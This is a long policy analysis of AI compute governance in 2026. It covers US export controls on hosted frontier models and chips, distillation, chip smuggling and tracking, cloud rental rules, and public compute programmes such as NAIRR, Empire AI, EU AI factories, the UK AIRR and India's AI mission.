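The letter of 12 June relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. That seems to describe a frontier model with unusual hacking abilities. But the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology as emerging. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

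Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises the further difficulty that the letter did not identify any item that people needed Fable 5 to build or use. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint needed to build a missile engine.

Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence agency in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. A risk involving Chinese military intelligence could justify refusing customers in China, and perhaps customers elsewhere who might be fronts for it. But it is hard to see how it justified locking out a Canadian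 engineer at Anthropic. The letter also named no military-intelligence use that the models would serve.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. This would be more orderly than sending a letter, because every developer would know which abilities require a licence. Publishing criteria takes longer, but the government had tested the models before their release and could have started earlier.

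### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds depend on the idea that a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export, although the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

Commerce long held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, and it said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology does not by itself amount to receiving it. The advisory opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about them at the end of June 2026.

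Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the order had a plausible legal framework, but he distinguishes three things Commerce might have been controlling. The first is the weights, which fit most easily into export law. Controlling them would not affect ordinary users, but mainly foreign staff at Anthropic, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards. The second is dangerous answers. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool, that text could itself be technology, and the user would certainly have received it. But most answers contain nothing like this, so a total ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous ones. The third is access itself, which the letter appears to control, although Commerce's earlier opinions seem to rule that out.

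Commerce's best reply is probably that access may eventually give away what the weights contain, if a rival can recreate much of a model by asking it millions of questions (distillation). The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. The comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because distillation may work much better than reverse engineering. Even so, the risk of distillation would at most justify controls on mass questioning, not on ordinary uses such as asking Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet, which don't give the user a copy of the model.

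The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use the exclusion for published software, since so many people had access to Fable 5. This looks like one of the weaker arguments against the order, because the public could use the model but could not obtain the software. It is also hard to reconcile with the main objection, which is that using a model reveals none of its technology. If that is true, offering the model to the public didn't publish its technology either.

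### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

No court has ruled on these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington to have the order set aside. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate law on economic sanctions.

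Legion's case would have been hard to win because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably and followed proper procedure. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A challenge to another order this short-lived could also end before a judge rules.

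Congress could settle the main question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. Critics of the June order see the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power now, because Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. This inference is reasonable, but legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

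The bill covers remote access only to items already subject to the export regulations, so a court might still have to decide whether a hosted model is such an item. Its most immediate use would be against Chinese companies that rent American chips over the internet.

### Distillation as a way around controls on weights

A developer can distil a rival's hosted model without stealing its weights, by using ordinary access to ask it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Collecting ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. The developer would need a reasonably good model to start with, and the copy would probably be strongest on the kinds of question the developer had asked.

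The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, required guards and vetted staff to protect model weights, but it would not have stopped anyone with an account from collecting the model's answers.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. American developers do routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and distillation is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, so a company that does this anyway may be breaking a contract.

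Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Stopping distillation could slow Chinese open models considerably if the official is right, but if the other two are right, American companies would lose customers and most of the gap would stay as it is. The sources are anonymous, and an outsider can rarely tell from a finished model how much of its ability came from another model's answers.

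Amodei has called for government action, and leading AI companies want antitrust protection so that they can share information about suspected distillers. Distillers can hide by spreading their requests across many accounts. Ten million questions over 20,000 accounts come to only 500 each, which could easily be an ordinary customer's use. One company might miss the pattern, but several companies comparing payment details and near-identical questions would have a better chance of finding it.

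The Remote Access Security Act could support a different response, in which named foreign companies need a licence to use certain American models. This requirement would be much narrower than the June order and would fit the purpose of export law better. But it would be easy to evade, because a distiller can buy access through an intermediary in a third country or use accounts opened under false names. Providers would have to identify their customers, and perhaps their customers' customers. Those checks would affect millions of people who have no interest in training a model.

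A licence requirement would not affect answers that a distiller has already collected. It also could not prevent anyone from distilling an American open-weight model, because a developer can run the downloaded weights on its own machines and generate as many answers as it likes. The developer would still need chips to generate those answers, and more chips to train its own model on them.

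## Withholding computing power: chip exports and cloud customers

Unlike model weights, chips are physical objects that companies have to make, ship and install. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is unusually easy to control because officials can detect, withhold and count it, and because a few companies dominate its supply. By December 2026, chips had become harder to withhold and the supply had become less concentrated.

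### Four properties of chips

Large data centres are still difficult to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner might hide an AI supercomputer underground or inside a factory, but nobody was known to have done so. However, finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. The owner would have to monitor customers' work and report it, which raises privacy problems.

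Chips are still as easy to count as they were in 2024, and their speeds are public. But the count is now a less reliable guide to what their owner can build, because better training methods and distillation produce more capable models on the same hardware.

Withholding computing power works because only one user can have a chip's computing power at a time, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, can refuse to ship chips to Beijing. But once a chip is in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, the data centre's owner decides who uses it and may rent it to a Chinese company or resell it.

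Concentration has weakened more in some parts of the supply chain than in others. Sastry and colleagues write that the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the best AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Those machines took decades to develop, so ASML's position is probably the hardest to challenge. Chip design is easier to enter. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that Alibaba says its own AI chips have reached mass production, and that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's processors. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling, in which buyers find or build another supply, among the risks of using compute as a means of control.

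### How a chip rule works

An export rule for chips combines a performance limit with conditions on the destination and the buyer. Together these determine whether a seller needs a licence and how likely officials are to grant it.

The American performance limit uses a measure called total processing performance. For most chips, it equals the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score about 36,000.

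Sellers have repeatedly designed chips to fit the limits. The October 2022 rules applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections. After officials closed that gap a year later, Nvidia offered the H20, which was slow at arithmetic but could read its memory quickly. Fast memory helps greatly in running a trained model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights.

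The current policy therefore limits memory speed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, covers chips that score below 21,000 and read less than 6,500 gigabytes a second from memory. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above it. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the applicant makes an unusually good case.

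| Sale | Licensing policy since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or MI325X, from the United States to China | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| The same chips, sent to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| The same chips, to a Chinese company's data centre outside China | Presumption of denial |
| Blackwell chips, to China | Presumption of denial |

The exporter must certify that American customers won't face delays and that the buyer will screen anyone using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate of around two million American sales, which would let China buy about a million.

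The chips, which are made in Asia, must also pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. Officials can inspect them there and collect a 25% import duty, which Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes as a parallel measure.

The exporter certifies nothing about the model that the buyer will train. The buyer could build a translation system or a model that writes cyberattacks, and could keep the weights private or publish them. There are separate rules against military uses, but no test of the finished model. The main difference from the rules described earlier is that a chip control limits who can build a model, and to some extent who can run one for millions of users, but not what the model can do or how its developer releases it. If the foreign company in the earlier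 example had trained Osprey on chips it already owned, no chip rule would have stopped it from publishing the weights.

The new policy had little effect at first, because Beijing discouraged the purchases. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold China no H200s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, had American permission to buy the chips, but none had received any, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though in its latest quarter it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China.

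### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is close to putting stricter rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That month China's government objected to this measure and two others, as reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to attach all three to the final bill. Their joint text of 8 December, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the measures but still needs final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*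 (2026).

| Measure | What it controls | Main provisions, as Faisal describes them |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Finished chips | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Chips already abroad | Commerce must require location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines | Limits on selling and servicing equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; allies get 150 days to adopt similar controls |

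Officials already presume that they will refuse Blackwell sales to China, but a president can change that licensing policy quickly. In 2025, President Trump considered selling China a Blackwell chip before settling on the H200. Banks presents his ban as support for the president's policy, but for 18 months it would also stop the president from relaxing that policy.

The Chip Security Act would address the loss of control over chips after delivery. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes inspections, company statements and "pings" as possible methods. In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away,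 because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the method is hard to fool unless someone extracts the chip's secret key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but Faisal reports that it recently said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track them. That makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe, at least for new chips whose owners cooperate.

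### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company that can't import a Blackwell chip may be able to rent one in another country. Because the chip doesn't move, the ordinary rules on shipping chips don't cover the rental. The *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that at the 3 December hearing the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Renting need not be expensive. At the speed and price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours and cost about $11 million.

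In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks to make such rentals visible. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the customer. The American companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

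The proposal never became a final rule. The reporting duty lost its legal basis when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could still have completed that part of the rule.

Identity checks would probably work better against unauthorised training than against distillers who use thousands of accounts. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, which is much easier when they are in one place, so a developer usually needs to rent thousands of them together. A government could therefore check only the largest rentals. The developer might still hide behind a shell company. The 2024 proposal also would not have covered an independent Malaysian provider that had bought its chips outright, so some customers would have moved there.

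Later measures target the chips rather than the cloud company's nationality. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that providing chips to train a model for a Chinese company could require a licence if the provider knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under the more specific January 2026 policy, an applicant must list remote users who are located in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or ultimately owned by companies from them. The facility that receives the chips must also control who rents them. The policy applies to H200-class chips going to China, so it does not cover a Blackwell chip already in Malaysia.

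The Remote Access Security Act would give officials wider authority over rentals. Faisal says the AI OVERWATCH Act also targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to Banks's July summary, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports of less advanced chips would not help unauthorised people gain remote access. The department could not certify this unless someone checked the customers, so Congress would in effect bring back identity checks as a condition of chip sales.

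### Chinese computing capacity and smuggling

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the paper's dataset and China had about 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's real share could be higher.

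Chinese production was also small. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His bureau later allowed H200 sales that could have reached about five times that number. In the bureau's announcement of the policy, he argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's military and its cyberattacks, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported in *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

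Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. The middle estimate is more than two-thirds of Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's 2025 output. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the rules, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

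A laboratory can also do a lot with fairly few chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. The middle estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for 68 clusters of that size. Developers need many more chips for experiments and serving customers, but the comparison shows why a control that stops most shipments may not stop a determined laboratory.

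Chinese open models have kept improving under the controls, and the best are only months behind closed models in cyber ability. That is a short delay for a policy now in its fifth year, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips may all have narrowed the actual gap.

### Whether the controls slow China down

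The best argument for the controls is that Chinese developers complain about a lack of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A laboratory with fewer chips can try fewer ideas and has less capacity to sell the resulting model. Both disadvantages can persist even when one of its models scores well on a benchmark.

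Opponents reply that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more efficient. DeepSeek's staff, for example, programmed part of each H800 to manage traffic between chips, which helped them cope with the chip's slower connections. This is a real gain, but DeepSeek published many of its methods, and an American company with ten times as many chips can use them too. More efficient methods therefore help a developer catch up only if its rivals are slow to copy them.

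The effect on China's chip industry is probably the stronger objection. The controls give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve. According to Techkoll, Huang argues that China should be able to buy older American technology to keep it dependent on American infrastructure. But Beijing was subsidising domestic chips well before 2022, and when Washington offered the H200, Beijing held up the purchases. This is fairly good evidence that relaxing the controls would not restore the old dependence, though it can't show whether China would have pursued self-sufficiency as urgently without the controls in the first place.

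Huawei and its competitors still have to manufacture the chips they design. If Chinese factories can't get or maintain the best machines, extra demand will raise prices and waiting times more than output. The MATCH Act's limits on equipment could then have a longer-lasting effect than the ban on Blackwell sales, if the Netherlands and Japan cooperate. Negotiators have already softened the act's proposed ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies such as ASML would need American permission instead.

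## Providing computing power to universities and the public

Chip controls keep computing power from certain buyers, but many governments also run public compute programmes, which supply it to researchers, small firms and public bodies that could not otherwise afford it. Successful applicants usually receive hours on a particular machine instead of cash.

An industrial subsidy instead pays a company to build something, such as a data centre or a chip factory, and the company then sells the capacity. A research exemption only lifts a legal duty and supplies no hardware. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to a model developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A European university that published its model for general use would probably lose this exemption. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities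 to the extent that they were doing academic research.

Companies also offer academics free or cheap use of their closed models. These academics get the models' answers, but not the weights or control of the chips the models run on.

### What academics have to work with

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four AI chips for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 66% rated their institution's machines three out of five or lower. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four graphics cards in a desktop computer. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so frustrated academics may have been more likely to answer it.

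A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined 5,889 papers that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and also found a median of four chips. Few papers disclosed the number, and when the researchers asked first authors, 46% said they had used more than their paper reported. The true median may therefore be somewhat higher, but it is far below the tens of thousands of chips used in a frontier training run.

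Access to computing power is also very uneven. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 15 of the 229 people who answered a question about hardware had about 86% of the chips reported.

Companies now build almost all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, 87 from industry and one from academia. But academics still publish most of the research. Hao and colleagues attributed 4,851 papers to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies. Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to attract more citations, but those institutions are also well known and well connected, so computing power may not be the cause.

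The shortage seems to affect what academics study more than how much they publish. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, only 17% of respondents trained even small models from scratch, while most adapted or ran existing ones. This limits controlled experiments on training. After OpenAI released the image model CLIP in 2021, for example, researchers gave too much credit to one part of its training method. In 2023, Google published the experiments that corrected this.

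### The main programmes in late 2026

| Programme | Who can apply | Money or hardware | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | US researchers and educators | $35 million over five years for an operations centre; partners supply the machines | More than 800 projects since January 2024 |
| California's CalCompute | Not yet settled | No appropriation by May 2026 | No machine |
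| New York's Empire AI | Researchers at ten member institutions | More than $500 million, public and private | More than 130 projects; a second machine opened in August 2026 |
| EU AI factories | Researchers, public bodies and companies | €1.5 billion for the first seven | 19 sites chosen, some still under construction |
| EU AI gigafactories | Similar users | Up to €10 billion of public money | Still taking bids |
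| UK AI Research Resource | UK researchers and companies | Part of a £1 billion pledge | Two supercomputers |
| India's AI mission | Start-ups, academics and public bodies | About ₹104 billion for the whole mission | 38,231 chips on offer; 190 projects approved by March 2026 |

NAIRR matches applicants with machines that federal agencies, universities and companies contribute. It has reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), while the National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 800 research projects. The new operations centre will run a portal, train users and coordinate suppliers. The centre's budget averages $7 million a year, too little to buy much hardware, so NAIRR will depend on what its partners, more than 25 of them private, choose to contribute.

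California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *CA SB53*) requires a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and a report is due by 1 January 2027. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the legislature had provided no money by May 2026, and officials cannot form the 14-member consortium without it. In August, the State of California's register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still showed no report. By then, SB 53's duties on developers had been in force for more than seven months.

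Empire AI has delivered more. Its first machine had 104 chips when it opened in 2024. The second, called Beta, cost $40 million and has 288 newer chips, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*. The governor's office reports in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) that more than 300 projects were already waiting to use it. The state names health care among the fields that will benefit, but Columbia University warns its researchers that Empire AI is not certified to hold sensitive clinical data. A much larger permanent facility is due at the end of 2027.

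The EU has two schemes, AI factories and AI gigafactories. The AI factories are public supercomputing centres with support staff that offer free help to small companies. The gigafactories are closer to an industrial subsidy. Industry will lead them, and governments will reduce investors' risk by buying computing time as an "anchor customer", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) says officials expect this to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. The public gets computing time for its money, but the main aim is to get the gigafactories built. Bids for one part of the scheme were due on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended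 the other deadline to 4 February 2027.

Britain's public AI computing resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The government has promised to expand national capacity twenty-fold in five years (UK government, *AIRR Compute Opportunity*, 2025). Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 390, so even after the promised expansion, Britain's public machines would be a much smaller part of the total than they are now.

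India lists chips owned by private cloud companies and subsidises their price, rather than running one big machine. The government said in Rajya Sabha (2025) that it would pay up to 40% of an eligible user's costs, which brings the rate to about ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar. Of the 190 approved projects, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms, according to Lokmat Times (2026). The number of chips on offer is a poor measure of how many people use them. The website veda.ng cites press reports of a gap between the two, though the government had not published those figures itself.

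### One application, from proposal to machine time

Suppose a biologist at a British university wanted 400,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI to train a model that designs proteins. (One chip-hour is one chip running for an hour.) She could have applied under the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours per project and about 8 million in total. Engineering biology was one of the call's priority areas.

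An applicant submits her proposal by 17 July. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, checks that she is eligible and that her topic falls within the call. Other applicants then review her proposal, and she reviews up to five of theirs. If she misses the review deadline, she is disqualified. The organisers divide applicants into pools so that nobody can improve their ranking by marking down a rival.

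The reviewers consider how well the project fits the priority areas, how ambitious it is, and whether the applicant has used such chips before and now needs more. They also consider ethics and responsible research. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers and allocate computing time to the top tier first, using a partial lottery if there isn't enough for every proposal in it. Proposals in the middle tier may also enter a lottery. UKRI and the responsible ministry make the final decision, and the earliest projects start on 24 August.

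Before the biologist can log in, her university must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. They forbid malicious software, fraud, terrorism and any commercial use. The ban on commercial use seems to conflict with the call, which invited companies to apply for industrial research. Users must comply with British and American export controls and, where relevant, the EU AI Act, and Bristol accepts no responsibility if they don't. Bristol can suspend an account or halt a program that it considers a security risk.

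None of the four assessment criteria requires a test of what the finished model can do. A reviewer might raise the danger of a protein-design model under ethics, but the reviewer could be a fusion physicist without the expertise to judge it. The biologist's university may have a biosafety committee, but it might not review software. The application also includes a section on trusted research, a British policy meant chiefly to protect sensitive work from hostile states. This section deals much more with who gets the research than with whether the research is dangerous in itself.

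NAIRR's process is quicker but has a similar gap. Applicants can send a proposal of under three pages at any time, and at least two reviewers consider it in a roughly monthly round, according to the NAIRR Pilot. The criteria in its *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* cover the project's theme, readiness and feasibility, the team's experience and its need for computing power, but not the hazards of the resulting model.

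### How close a grant comes to the legal thresholds

A modern AI chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second might do 4 × 10^14 useful ones in practice. An hour on such a chip would therefore supply 3,600 × 4 × 10^14, or 1.44 × 10^18, useful operations.

| Use of the machine | Chip-hours | Operations | Compared with the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small UK "Gateway" grant | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | About 700 times below |
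| 64 chips for 30 days | 46,080 | 6.6 × 10^22 | About 150 times below |
| Largest grant in the UK call | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | About 5 times below |
| Everything in the UK call | 8 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | Just above |
| 5,000 chips for 90 days | 10.8 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | Above |

Ordinary grants are therefore far below the EU line, and exempting research from the duties that apply above it would make no difference to most academics. A national machine working on a single project could reach it. The last row shows roughly what Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips, could do in three months if nobody else used it. A hypothetical gigafactory with 75,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in about four days and the American threshold of 10^26 in about 39 days.

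Something close to this has already happened. In 2025 Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly two-thirds of the EU figure.

The figures are less reassuring for specialised biological models. The biologist's 400,000 chip-hours come to about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, almost six times the rescinded American reporting threshold for such models. A medium-sized public grant can therefore pay for a model that its developer would once have had to report to the US government.

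### The case for public machines

Independent safety research is probably the best reason to fund computing power for universities and the public, because some of it needs more than four chips. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, required training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training one model of that size, Pythia-6.9B, takes 170 days on four A100s, a common data-centre chip. That run uses about 300 billion tokens, so it takes around 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Sixty-four newer chips would finish it in under six days, so a 30-day grant of those chips would cover five such models.

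Some academics already use company hardware. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) mentions joint projects and student internships that give them access to the computing clusters of Google, Meta and Nvidia. This works for much research, but it is awkward for researchers who want to publish unflattering results about the company whose hardware they use.

Existing programmes only partly serve this purpose. NAIRR's goals include the interpretability and security of AI, but the UK call favoured fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. The university group that wanted to study Osprey's weaknesses in the earlier example would have struggled to fit that call. It could instead try the Gateway route, which UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes as open to AI research and development generally. The route's 10,000 chip-hours should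 be enough to run a downloaded model for some time. A government that justifies public compute on safety grounds should still reserve some hours for safety research.

Supporters also expect public machines to increase competition. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that computing power tends to be concentrated among a few owners because they can easily meter it and deny it to others. Cheap computing time helps a start-up test an idea, but it does much less to create a rival to OpenAI, since a company that succeeds must then find chips to serve its customers. Business Standard (2026) reached a similar conclusion after talking to Indian executives and researchers, who thought subsidised computing power was unlikely to close the country's capability gap on its own.

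The argument that providing computing power helps train people is more modest and easier to believe. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Students at those institutions cannot practise running such jobs, a skill that every frontier developer uses and that government testing centres such as AISI and CAISI also need.

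### Cost and capture

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a grant of 64 chips for 30 days costs about $92,000. A large training run on 5,000 chips for 90 days costs $21.6 million, as much as about 234 of those grants. A programme that tried to match the leading companies would therefore serve very few people and probably still fall behind. Sharing the machine among many small projects avoids competing with those companies, but it leaves the academic share of leading models near zero.

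Opponents also worry that companies will capture the programmes. NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources, some of them AI and cloud companies. This is practical because suppliers know which resources are available, and peer reviewers judge the proposals before the committee matches them to resources. But a supplier still has some say over which projects get its machines, and researchers who build their software around one company's platform may find it expensive to leave.

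In Europe the concern is more about foreign firms. In March 2026 the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* urged officials to choose gigafactories in a way that reduced dependence on non-EU providers. The forum represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, which would benefit from such a policy.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a different kind of capture as "public risk, private reward", where the state pays for the research and a company keeps the profits. It suggests returning part of any royalties to the public machines. Bristol's terms are simpler and require users to share their results. To reduce dependence on suppliers, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends independent review, open standards and software that users can move between machines. These measures seem sensible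 and fairly cheap, but they work only if someone checks who gets the computing hours.

Universities can capture a programme too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the top tier of American research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023. These researchers may write better proposals or have more projects that need the hardware. But well-equipped universities also have staff to help with applications, and the British and American criteria both reward previous experience, which favours people who already had access. Small starter grants partly remedy this.

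### Paying for access to existing models instead

A government could spend the same money on subscriptions to the best closed models. For a chemist who wants help analysing data, this is probably the better purchase, because no university machine can produce a model as good as the leading commercial ones. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) points out that research grants are rarely set up to pay for such subscriptions, even though they serve the same purpose as other spending on computing.

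Companies already offer researchers free or discounted access. Anthropic has offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats for a year, and credits of up to $50,000 per project. OpenAI promised 100,000 researchers free access in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Since 23 November 2026, approved applicants have been able to get three seats for up to 12 months, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

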